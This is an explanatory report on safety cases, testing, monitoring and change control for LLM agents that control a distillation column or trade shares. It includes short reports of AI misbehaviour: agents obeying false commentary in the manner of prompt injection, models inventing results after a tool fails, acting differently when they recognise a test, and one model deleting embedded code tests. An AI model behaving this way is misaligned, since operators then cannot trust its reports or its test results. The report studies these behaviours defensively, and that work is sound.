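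RTS 6 requires automated surveillance for manipulation, but the alerts need not appear until the start of the next trading day, or the end of that day if the process is partly manual. By then an agent could have repeated the pattern hundreds of times. A firm can prevent this pattern by blocking the agent from having buy and sell orders in the same share at once. Other patterns, especially those involving several related products, are harder to describe in a simple rule.

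Order limits also don't check whether a trade suits the account's owner. One of Robinhood's sample requests is for an agent to build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. That might be reasonable for someone investing a small part of their savings, but not for a retired customer who has deposited everything. A pre-trade control would treat both customers' orders the same way. To prevent unsuitable trades, a broker would need to know the customer's circumstances, or at least limit the share of their savings that an agent could control.

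An agent can lose a great deal without exceeding its position limit. If it buys and resells $20 million of shares ten times a day, and each purchase or sale costs 0.02%, it loses $80,000 a day, or $20 million over 250 trading days. Adoni reports that in recent public contests with real money, most AI models lost money and traded too much. They also made very different decisions when given the same instructions. A firm can limit such losses by capping daily turnover and stopping the agent after it has lost, say, $50,000 in a day or $200,000 in a month. Knight had automatic loss limits for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router.

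Each firm's limits apply only to its own orders, so they can't prevent many firms' agents from selling the same shares at the same moment.

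## Checking for many agents acting alike

Suppose ten firms each use a trading agent that wrongly sells 1% of the time when news arrives. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten agents wrongly sell together is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which in practice means never. If the errors share a cause, this can happen up to 1% of the time. Each firm sees a 1% error rate either way, so it can't tell from its own tests which case applies. If even one error in ten comes from a cause that affects every agent, all ten err together about 0.1% of the time, which is 10¹⁷ times as often as with independent errors.

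Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It can defeat several protective layers around one agent, for example when two layers share a pressure sensor. It can also make agents in different companies fail together. If several firms rent the same model, one update from the vendor may change all their agents at once. Agents built on different models can still be misled by the same false news story. A shared objective can cause trouble even if no agent makes an error. If every agent sells a share once its price has fallen 5%, each sale pushes the price down further and may trigger the next.

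The same thing can happen in a plant. Suppose ten columns like the one in the example share a cooling tower, and a change in the feed leads all ten agents to raise their column's steam from 10 to 11 tonnes an hour on the same afternoon. Every agent stays within its band, but the tower has to remove the heat from ten extra tonnes of steam an hour, so the water it returns gets warmer. The gateways check only the flow of cooling water, which is still normal. The worst-setpoint calculation therefore has to assume that all ten columns are at 11 tonnes an hour at once.

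### When agents calm a market

Economists say traders are "herding" when they ignore their own information and copy others, which can inflate a bubble or deepen a crash. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether LLMs do this. They repeated an earlier experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, with four LLMs in place of the people. Each trader could buy or sell an asset worth either 0 or 100 after seeing the earlier trades and a private signal that was right 70% of the time.

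In the two versions that the professionals had also played, the LLMs bought on good signals and sold on bad ones in 61% and 97% of decisions, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. The LLMs made the same trade regardless of their signal in at most 9% of decisions, and those trades went against the trend.

Part of this independence came from a mistake. In nearly two thirds of their decisions, the LLMs valued the asset from their own signal alone and ignored what earlier trades revealed. Firms would probably try to correct this mistake because it loses them money. After Hansen and Lee told the models when copying others was the best strategy, the models herded in 47% of decisions in one version of the experiment, up from none.

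Other simulations found that LLMs can steady prices. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), LLM traders mostly kept prices near the asset's underlying value in a type of experiment where human traders have often produced bubbles and crashes. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), Ross, So and colleagues simulated a market in one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As LLM agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. With only LLM agents, the price differed from the true value by an average of about 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model.

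### When they fail together

Ross and colleagues then gave every agent the same false commentary. In each round, eight messages claimed that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower one. With only LLM agents in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral.

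This is a severe test, because all the messages agreed and included an instruction. It partly measures how readily an agent obeys text in its input, as a prompt injection test does. But a false story in a popular news feed could affect many firms' agents in a similar way.

A shared flaw can also come from the model itself. In one variation, Hansen and Lee used red for good signals and green for bad ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought on every bad signal and sold on every good one, although its instructions defined the colours. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. If ten firms had used the older model with such a display, all ten agents would have made the same mistake.

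Agents can also learn the same bad habit separately. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulated a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could withdraw early. Early withdrawals force the fund to sell assets at a loss, which leaves less for those who stay. Investors who withdrew were guaranteed 1. In the version with default risk, those who stayed received up to 2 if the fund succeeded and nothing if it failed. With a 90% chance of success, staying would be worth 1.8 on average if nobody withdrew, and about 1.2 if all 29 others who could withdraw early did so.

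Some of the simulated investors used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that scores each action by the rewards it has brought. They withdrew too often, even when staying was better regardless of what the others did. When an investor stayed and occasionally lost money, its score for staying fell, so it stayed less often and had fewer chances to correct the score. Anand and colleagues call this the "hot stove effect", after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

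The LLM investors, all copies of DeepSeek's R1 model, were barely affected by the risk of default. But when the best choice depended on what the others would do, they chose differently, despite identical prompts and a temperature of 0. Some stayed because they predicted that the rest would stay, while others assumed the worst and withdrew. Using the same model therefore doesn't guarantee the same action, especially when a decision is close. The outcome is also hard to predict, which is a problem for whoever has to keep enough cash in the fund.

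### Whether better models are more alike

Ross and colleagues argue that agents may not become safer as a group as their models improve, because better models may also become more similar. They gave seven LLMs 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's response that depended on the gap between price and true value. They then measured how closely the remainders matched in each of the 21 pairs of models. Pairs with higher scores on general tests matched more closely, while sharing a provider made no significant difference.

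To see why this matters, let σ² be the variance of one agent's remainder, ρ the average correlation between two agents and N the number of agents. The variance of the group's average is then:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more agents join, because independent deviations cancel out. The second term doesn't depend on N. Ross and colleagues measured σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010, which gives these results:

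| Number of agents | Variance if independent | Variance with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.010 |

With this much correlation, going from ten agents to 1,000 makes almost no difference.

The link to capability is less certain. The remainders may not be errors, because the scenarios also varied recent price trends and analysts' views, and two good models might sensibly respond to those in the same way. Weak models may also match less because their answers are more random. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are not independent observations. Each market simulation used copies of a single model, so none tested whether a mixture of strong models is riskier than a mixture of weak ones.

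### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments on whether LLM agents calm markets mostly tested different things, though their results seem to disagree. Hansen and Lee tested whether agents copy each other and explicitly left aside the risk of many firms using the same model. Agents that never look at each other's trades can still all sell if they separately draw the same conclusion from the same news.

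The information also differed. Hansen and Lee's agents received private signals, so one with a bad signal might sell while another with a good one bought. In the false-commentary test, every agent read the same misleading messages. The fund experiment supports this explanation. When each LLM investor received a slightly different private signal about the fund's prospects, they all reasoned in much the same way, but in one example the differing signals led 14 to stay and 16 to withdraw. LLM agents seem likely to steady a market when their information is accurate or varied, and to destabilise it when they share a mistake.

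Nobody yet knows how often real markets would be in each condition. Large firms buy many of the same news and data services, but they also have their own research, clients and limits. The simulations also leave out much of what happens in a real market. For example, if agents pushed a share 25% below its true value, a hedge fund that noticed could buy it and push the price back up. But traders who had bought with borrowed money might have to sell as the price fell, which would make the fall worse.

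LLMs are poor substitutes for human traders in such experiments. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* cautions against using them this way, and *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) found that LLM agents' decisions to switch trading styles only partly matched theories of human behaviour. An LLM in a simulation is a better guide to how a real LLM agent will behave, but only if both have the same model, prompt, data and limits. None of these experiments used agents that firms use for trading.

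### Grid operators with more options

A power grid can also perform worse as more of its operators adopt AI, even if their tools share no flaw. In a RAND working paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated companies that generate power and companies that supply it to consumers. The companies took turns choosing how much power to produce or take. They usually chose an option that was good for them, but occasionally chose a poor one. The simulation scored the whole grid on costs, benefits and any mismatch between supply and demand, with a best score of about zero.

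Companies with AI could choose from every possible action, while the rest could only make small changes to what they were already doing. Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 turns for each level of adoption. With one or three AI users on each side of the market, the average final score was around −15,000. With six or more on each side, the score fell to about −4.5 million in a growing number of runs and stayed there.

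These scores don't translate directly into money or hours of blackout, and the paper gives no percentage loss. The simulation doesn't include overloaded lines or cascading failures, and the researchers couldn't fully reproduce the earlier model they built theirs on. The paper has not had formal peer review.

The decline happened because a company with AI could occasionally make a very large wrong move, which companies limited to small changes couldn't offset. Giving AI users faster decisions, more reliable communications or a better chance of picking the best option didn't cause the same decline. When every company could make only small changes, the grid stayed stable, but its score settled at about −970,000, well below the score with a few AI users. A limit on step size like the column's would probably help a grid, but a very tight limit could make it much less efficient.

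### Stopping a whole market

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden said that trading firms seem to use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. If many agents responded alike to the same trigger, they could make prices swing more in a crisis, especially if their objectives had drifted. She argued that authorities should ask whether the agents' behaviour can be observed and contained across the whole system, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly. A firm's own kill switch stops only that firm's orders. One possibility she raised for study is a guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

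Stock markets already have circuit breakers. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close normally stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it again, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. These breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020. Separate price limits can pause trading in a single share. European venues also pause trading after sharp moves, and each venue sets its own thresholds.

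A circuit breaker works whatever caused prices to fall, so nobody has to prove that an AI model is at fault. But it triggers only after prices have moved a long way. The American market-wide breakers didn't trigger in the flash crash of May 2010, which Ross and colleagues say briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value. Regulators later tightened the thresholds. A breaker also wouldn't trigger if a share should have risen by 20% but didn't because every agent had misread the news.

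A trading pause gives people time to reconsider, but an LLM agent that reads the same false story 15 minutes later will probably reach the same conclusion. The pause then helps only if someone corrects the story or disconnects the agent. Stopping only AI agents would let people keep buying, but the venue would need to know which orders came from agents and which models they used. Such a stop could also leave many firms with half-finished trades at the same time.

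*Project Logos* (2026) may provide some of the missing evidence. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is running the project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. They plan to compare LLM-based portfolio managers with ones that follow fixed rules in a simulated market, and to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike. The project page, last updated on 4 June 2026, lists the project as ongoing and gives no results.

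### What one firm can do, and what it can't see

A firm with several agents can use different models, but it should test how differently they behave instead of assuming that models from different vendors make different mistakes. It could give two models the same 100 scenarios, including some with false news or missing data. If each model is wrong in ten scenarios and the errors are independent, both should be wrong in about one. If both are wrong in six, the second model adds little protection. Giving the agents different data sources may help more than changing the vendor, since the same false report can mislead both models.

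Random timing can also help. If ten agents each sell $20 million of the same share in the same second, the market has to absorb $200 million. If each waits a random time of up to ten minutes, sales average $20 million a minute, and later agents can respond to the new price. But the total is still $200 million, and in a falling market the last seller gets the worst price, so a firm has little reason to wait unless others do too. Random delays are easier to arrange for the ten columns, because they have one owner. The delays would also give engineers time to see the cooling water warming before every column reached 11 tonnes.

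Joint stress tests need cooperation between firms. Testing each agent against past prices won't show what happens when other agents react to its orders. Breeden describes simulations with several rounds, in which participants learn what the others have done and respond. A firm on its own can approximate this with copies of its own agent and a few public models, but it has to guess how its competitors' agents behave.

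Only a supervisor or system operator can see how much the system depends on one model or data source. A vendor may know how many trading firms use its model, but not what positions they hold. RAND recommends that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI in the electricity system. Ross and colleagues want audits of how similarly agents behave across whole populations, alongside tests of individual models. A supervisor could send the same scenarios to every large firm and compare the orders their agents propose, without needing to see the prompts.

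A grid's system operator could extend the N-1 test by treating all the sites that share a model as one element. Suppose 40 battery sites use the same model, and each agent may change its site's output by up to 5 MW. If all 40 made the same wrong move, the grid would need 200 MW of reserve. If only 150 MW is available, the operator could allow at most 30 of the sites to use that model, or reduce each site's limit to 3.75 MW. Only the system operator can calculate the total, because each battery owner knows only its own limit.

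## Writing and challenging the safety case

By this stage the column's owner has a hazard analysis, test records, a layer calculation and a completed site test. A safety case combines them into one argument for switching the agent on, so that an outsider can check each step for weaknesses.

### Where safety cases come from

The practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, links its development to three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Kelly (2011) adds the Clapham rail crash and notes that these industries already had safety standards, often prescriptive codes. An operator could follow such a code without systematically working out what might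 go wrong at its own site.

Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, recommended combining prescriptive rules with a duty on each operator to write a safety case. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, argues that prescriptive rules alone could never have kept up with changing technology or covered offshore platforms that differ so much in design. This reasoning applies at least as well to AI agents, which differ from plant to plant and can change with every model version.

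British nuclear site licences now require an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, as ONR's *Safety cases* (2026) explains. The rail standard EN 50129 also requires a safety case, according to Hobbs's *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015).

### The parts of the argument

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the agent causes at most one dangerous excursion a year". The evidence for it might be a record of three column-years without an excursion. The argument is the reasoning that links the record to the claim, here by the rule of three. The context is the claim's scope, such as which column and which version of the agent it covers. An assumption is something the argument relies on without proof, for example that future summers will be no hotter than those in the record.

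Safety arguments of this kind make a claim probable but not certain. Hawkins traces their structure to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s included a qualifier, which states how sure the author is, and a rebuttal, which describes circumstances in which the claim would be false. Engineers often leave out both parts.

Engineers most often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The top claim, or goal, goes in a rectangle at the top of the page. A parallelogram below it gives the strategy for splitting that goal into smaller goals, which have their own rectangles. Each branch ends in a circle that refers to a piece of evidence. Context goes in boxes with rounded ends and assumptions go in ovals marked "A", to the side of the goal or strategy they affect. A small diamond under a goal means that nobody has supported it yet. ONR doesn't require any particular notation,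 and a numbered list can work just as well for a short case.

### The column agent's case

Kelly's six-step method, which Hawkins summarises, builds the argument from the top down. It starts with the top claim, which here is that the agent's control of the steam leads to no more than 5 × 10⁻⁴ over-pressure releases a year.

The second step is to define the terms. "The agent" means one model version with one prompt and one set of settings, working through the gateway at 9 to 11 tonnes of steam an hour. "Over-pressure" excludes a leak from a damaged pump seal, which can happen at normal pressure and needs its own claim.

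The author then chooses a strategy, which here is to multiply the excursion frequency by the trip's PFD, as in the LOPA. The fourth step is to write down the strategy's assumptions, which are that failures are independent and that there is no more than about one demand on the trip a year. In the last two steps, the author derives the smaller claims and attaches evidence to each.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A reason it may be false |
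|---|---|---|
| The agent causes at most one dangerous excursion a year | Three clean column-years of live running, supported by simulated cooling failures | The vendor changed the model halfway through |
| The trip has a PFD of at most 5 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 design records, failure data for the parts, results of routine tests | The valve sticks more often at this plant than in the supplier's data |
| Excursions and trip failures are independent | Drawings that show separate sensors, logic and valves, and a test that the agent's account cannot reach the trip | One technician calibrates both pressure sensors with the same faulty gauge |
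| The owner controls changes to the agent, the gateway and the trip | Approval records, and a daily comparison of the running versions with the approved ones | A hosted model changes without a new version number |

The first two figures multiply to 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is exactly the target and leaves no margin. If one excursion in 1,000 came from a fault that also disabled the trip, there would be about 1.5 × 10⁻³ releases a year, three times the target. A trip with a PFD of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ would allow such a fault in one excursion in 4,000. Showing by test that the fault is that rare would take about 12,000 excursions without it, which is not feasible, so the evidence for independence has to come from inspecting the design and the maintenance routine.

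Even so, the agent's excursion rate is the weakest part of the argument, mainly because of the assumptions behind the statistics. An unchanging agent that caused four excursions a year would have only about a six-in-a-million chance of getting through three column-years without one. But the owner can't show that the agent will stay the same, or that the next three years will resemble the last three.

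It may be easier to replace this claim than to defend it. The new claim could be that there will be at most one demand on the trip a year, supported by the worst-setpoint calculation, the plant's record of cooling failures and tests of the gateway. All of this evidence would remain valid after a model update. A reviewer could still ask whether the calculation covers the other columns on the same cooling tower.

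Hawkins recommends separating three kinds of argument that authors often mix. The risk argument should contain only things that play a direct part in causing or preventing the hazard, such as the trip. The confidence argument gives reasons to trust the evidence, such as the skill of the technicians who tested the trip. The operational argument covers what staff must keep doing during operation, so the claim about changes belongs there. When authors mix all three, the result is often so long that readers lose track of why the column is supposed to be safe.

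Under Hawkins's method, the author also pauses after each level of the argument to look for challenges. Some challenges are evidence that a claim is false, such as a log of two excursions in a year on an identical column. Others undercut the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, reviewers might discover that operators had switched the agent off on every hot day. The record of three clean column-years would still be accurate, but it would not be evidence of how the agent behaves on hot days.

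### Methods for learned and autonomous systems

Several methods adapt safety cases to machine learning or autonomy, and they differ in how much the author has to know about the model.

The University of York's AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, covers a single learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a section of the safety argument. The process produces 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians.

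AMLAS works well for turning vague needs into testable requirements. In one example, a car has to identify pedestrians in their correct position, so the box its model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. For the column, "raise steam only when it is safe" could become "never propose an increase when cooling-water flow is below 90% of normal".

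However, AMLAS mainly addresses offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before using it. The column's owner didn't train the LLM and can't inspect its training data, so the data and training stages would be nearly empty. The other four stages are still useful. In the first, Hawkins and colleagues let engineers set less demanding requirements for the model where parts that don't use machine learning provide redundancy, as the gateway and the trip do on the column.

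SACE, also from York, covers the whole autonomous system. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes it as an eight-stage process for systems that can take decisions without direct human control in complex but known settings. Engineers derive the safety requirements by analysing the system in its surroundings, which they can do without having trained the model. SACE suits a distillation column because engineers know that setting well, but it would be harder to use for a trading agent, whose surroundings include other traders' secret strategies.

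UL 4600 is an American standard for judging whether a safety case is good enough. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* describes the standard's original scope as autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. UL 4600 requires a few specific items, such as a hazard log, but leaves the design process to the developer. It also sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass mark for safety, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*. The column's owner would therefore still have to justify the figure of 5 × 10⁻⁴.

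UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who can work for the same company. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical substance. This arrangement is a weak check on a team that has convinced itself that its product is safe. UL 4600 is probably most useful to the column's owner as a checklist for finding omissions in the safety case.

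Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 concentrates on finding reasons for doubt. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), reports that conventional assurance cases had struggled with autonomous systems based on machine learning. People writing a case have to search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim or the reasoning behind it may be wrong. They also write counterclaims, or even a complete countercase. For the column, one engineer might have to make the strongest possible argument that a release will occur within ten years.

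Every defeater then needs an answer. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One claim in the case is "Incident monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within 1 day". If someone finds a defeater for the evidence behind this claim, the people who wrote the case can refute it or change the system to mitigate it. They may also be able to record it as a residual doubt, but whoever approves the system then has to accept that doubt. The method doesn't specify how much doubt is acceptable, so its users have to set their own thresholds.

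For an agent built on a rented general model, SACE and Assurance 2.0 fit best, because both still work when the operator knows little about how the model was made. The owner could add the requirements and verification stages of AMLAS when testing the agent itself. The missing evidence about training would be a residual doubt, which should be recorded in the safety case. This doubt matters less if the top claim depends on the worst permitted setpoint instead of the agent's choices.

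### Bias, paperwork and false precision

Nancy Leveson, whose accident model led to STPA, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) uses the term to mean an argument for why a system is safe. Someone who starts from that conclusion can easily collect evidence for it and overlook evidence against it, which is confirmation bias. Chris Hobbs cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to write a safety case free of this bias.

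The Nimrod accident is the standard example of paperwork replacing analysis. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech by the judge who led the official review, describes the failings of that case. The air force had outsourced the work to the manufacturers, and the crews and engineers who used the aircraft had no part in it. During a slide presentation, the manufacturers handed over the case as complete and officials signed it off, although about 40% of the risks were still open or poorly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

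Haddon-Cave found similar faults described in evidence to an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Auditors had followed paper trails without checking what happened in practice. He also warns that GSN diagrams can grow to several yards long and that their complexity can give false comfort. LLMs could make this worse, since they can produce hundreds of fluent pages in an afternoon. ONR now expects authors to disclose where they used AI to draft text, build arguments or carry out safety analysis.

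Confidence figures can also be misleadingly precise. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each of the column's four sub-claims. The chance that all four are true is about 81% if the doubts are unrelated, could be as high as 95% if they all have the same cause, and is 80% in the worst case. None of these figures allows for a claim that everyone forgot to include. The 95% in the rule of three is a confidence level, not the chance that the claim is true.

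NASA (2016) found that several proposed techniques for calculating confidence in a safety argument can give implausible results and need validation. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can capture confidence, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). An owner can still use numbers for individual parts, such as the trip's PFD, but should list the remaining doubts in words rather than combine everything into one percentage.

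### How defenders reply

Supporters mostly accept these criticisms but say they apply to badly written cases. Haddon-Cave himself calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", since their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. He also wanted them to be short, written in-house and easy to understand, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. For the column, this means operators who have seen the condenser foul should help write the case, even if a consultant draws the diagrams.

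Wilkinson's answer to confirmation bias is a strong regulator, and he thinks Leveson gave too little attention to the regulator's role. British and Australian offshore regulators are supposed to challenge each case rigorously, which requires well-qualified staff with enough status to disagree with an oil company. Few plant owners will have a regulator who knows much about LLM agents. They can hire an independent assessor instead, but the assessor must be able to refuse approval, and payment shouldn't depend on a favourable verdict.

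It helps if a team searches for defeaters in its own safety case before the assessor arrives, but it may choose weak ones that it can easily answer. The owner could compare the team's list with one written separately by operators or by engineers from another site. If the second list contains five serious defeaters and the team found only one of them, the team has probably missed others besides those four.

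There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues, who work at York, where much of the method originated, call the evidence for their value "poor". The main review they discuss relied on earlier literature and on interviews in which practitioners described their own work. The effect of safety cases is hard to study because researchers can't easily build the same plant with and without one, and companies seldom publish their cases. Sujan (2016) notes criticism that safety cases encourage a tick-box approach.

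Wilkinson disputes Leveson's statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. He says she gave no source and that North Sea data don't support it. But the data he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore rules took effect, so they can't be used to compare the periods before and after. He also quotes a 2003 review by the Vectra Group, which found good support for the view that the rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies said the work had made them think about their operations in a structured way for the first time. Others questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. The Vectra review covered perceived benefits, and Wilkinson had helped to develop the offshore rules as a regulator, so neither the review nor his argument settles the question.

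This evidence gives an owner good reason to write a safety case as a way of finding mistakes. But the owner shouldn't count the document itself as another layer of protection, and the column's LOPA gives no credit for it.

### The nearest equivalents in trading

Trading firms have two partial counterparts to a safety case: the annual self-assessment under RTS 6 and the chief executive's annual certification under Rule 15c3-5. Both usefully make senior people answer for the firm's controls. But neither rule requires the firm to say how often its agent may cause a serious loss, or to explain why the evidence supports that figure. A firm can truthfully report that it limits the value of each order without showing that the limit would stop a faulty basket of orders. Citigroup's London desk was in this position in 2022.

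A firm could write a safety case voluntarily. Suppose it claims that its agent, which can hold at most $20 million of shares and can't borrow, will lose more than $1 million in a day at most once in ten years. The firm would need to show that the position limit works, that trading costs stay small, and that the shares fall by more than 5% in a day at most once in ten years. A reviewer could rebut the last claim immediately, because the American market fell by at least 7% on four days in March 2020. The firm would then have to lower the limit or accept a larger loss. It could complete its self-assessment without discovering this problem.

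### What a model developer can contribute

Some AI developers are also starting to prepare safety cases for their models, and many publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and known problems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) ties each safety case to a specific operational context. For a developer, that context is usually general use by many customers, and the claims tend to concern dangers such as help with cyberattacks. A good argument that few people can misuse a model for hacking gives almost no support to a claim that an agent will control steam safely in a plant.

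An operator can't take an error rate from a system card either, because the software around a model can greatly change how often it oversteps, and the column's agent has its own prompt, tools and gateway. A card also describes the version of the model the developer tested, which may not be the one the vendor supplies a few months later.

In 2026, a system card is most useful to a plant owner as a source of defeaters. If the developer reports that hidden instructions sometimes deceive the model, the owner should add tests with false maintenance notes. If the developer reports that the model invents results after a tool fails, the owner should test what happens when the purity analyser returns nothing. If the model sometimes recognises a test and behaves differently, this would undercut all the simulator results in the column's safety case.

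## Monitoring, changing and stopping the agent after release

An approval covers one agent on one plant, and both will change. On a distillation column, for example, the condenser gets dirty, the feed may come from a new supplier, and a technician may fit a flow meter that reads in kilograms instead of tonnes. The agent changes when engineers edit its prompt or the vendor updates or withdraws the model. The approval should therefore have an end date, such as 12 months after signing, so that someone checks for unreported changes.

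These changes weaken different parts of the safety case. A new model makes the agent's test record out of date but doesn't affect the worst-setpoint calculation. A dirty condenser can invalidate that calculation even if the software hasn't changed, and may also make the agent less accurate.

Changes to tools are easy to miss. In an experiment in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol called a tool without naming a recipient, when the default was safe. While the call waited for permission, an update changed the default. All 12 calls held this way then had the new effect, unintended by the model. The gateway should tie each approval to the tool's version and reject the call if the version has changed.

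An agent's memory can go out of date too. *Experience Rot* (2026) tests agents whose experience comes from an earlier version of a tool, and reports that they can fail at tasks that agents with no experience complete. After changing a tool, engineers should clear any notes the agent has saved about it.

### How much behaviour changes between versions

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 test questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed between two models if the share of correct answers differed by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. Between any two of the models, 12% to 24% of the questions in each test changed reliably, some for the better and some for the worse. Even where the average score rose, performance got reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the questions.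 The same method could not have confirmed any of the 457 changes if each model had answered each question only once.

Some of the changes affected only the form of the answer. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored small differences in format. A gateway also checks format strictly, so if it requires "10.2" and the new model sends "10.2 t/h", it will reject a sensible proposal.

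Agents' working habits also change between model versions. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 looked up past records 0.14 times per task and GPT-5.5 did so 6.41 times. On the column, such a change would expose the agent to many more old maintenance notes. Habits can disappear and later return. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku 3 kept all the small tests embedded in Python code, Haiku 3.5 deleted them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all again.

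None of these experiments involved industrial control, and Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes fail, so easier tasks would probably show fewer changes. Small updates can do little harm. With one grading method in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), only 2.3% of judgements got worse between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. But engineers can't easily predict which cases will get worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for easily measured warning signs, such as low confidence, and found none that works everywhere, so the owner has to rerun the whole test set.

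A vendor can also change a hosted model without announcing it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities returned for the next token. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the models, but none in the 19 that OpenAI hosted. No provider confirmed a change, and some may have been hardware changes. The check costs about 14 cents a year per model, so the column's owner could easily run it, but only if the vendor reveals these probabilities. Otherwise, the owner could run a few "canary" test cases every day. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends such cases for this purpose.

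### When the vendor retires the model

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. An older version of the page promised six months, so an owner who needs a particular notice period should put it in the contract. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and perhaps two weeks for previews, with less if safety or compliance requires it. However, its deprecation list gives GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months, from October 2026 to January 2027.

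Many developers don't replace a retiring model in time. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) estimates, from a search of public software projects, that 82% of changes replacing a retired model came after the shutdown date. The share was 89% for Anthropic's models and 13% for an OpenAI service whose users had a year's notice. Not all the late changes were repairs, because some of the applications were not in active use. Some developers learned of the retirement only from an error message.

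About 8% of the genuine migrations failed silently. One program that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. The equivalent on the column would be error-handling code that kept returning the last setpoint, which would make the agent look unusually steady. An owner can avoid forced retirement by running an open-weight model on its own servers, but then has to maintain them.

### A change procedure

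The owner first records what the approval covers: the dated model version and its settings, the prompt, the tools with their defaults, the documents the agent can search, its permissions and the gateway's limits. Each day, a program compares every running copy with this record, because Knight Capital's failure began with one server that an update had missed. If any copy differs from the record, the program blocks the agent.

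Engineers then classify each proposed change by the evidence it could invalidate, as part of the plant's ordinary management-of-change process. The size of an edit is a poor guide, because changing one line of a prompt can change many of the agent's answers.

| Class | Examples on the column | Evidence needed | Authority until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Narrower steam band, removed tool | Gateway check within a day | Acts within the new limits at once |
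| Limited change | Reworded prompt, new source of notes | Full test set | Recommend |
| Plant change | New feed, different condenser | New worst-setpoint calculation, then the full test set | Recommend |
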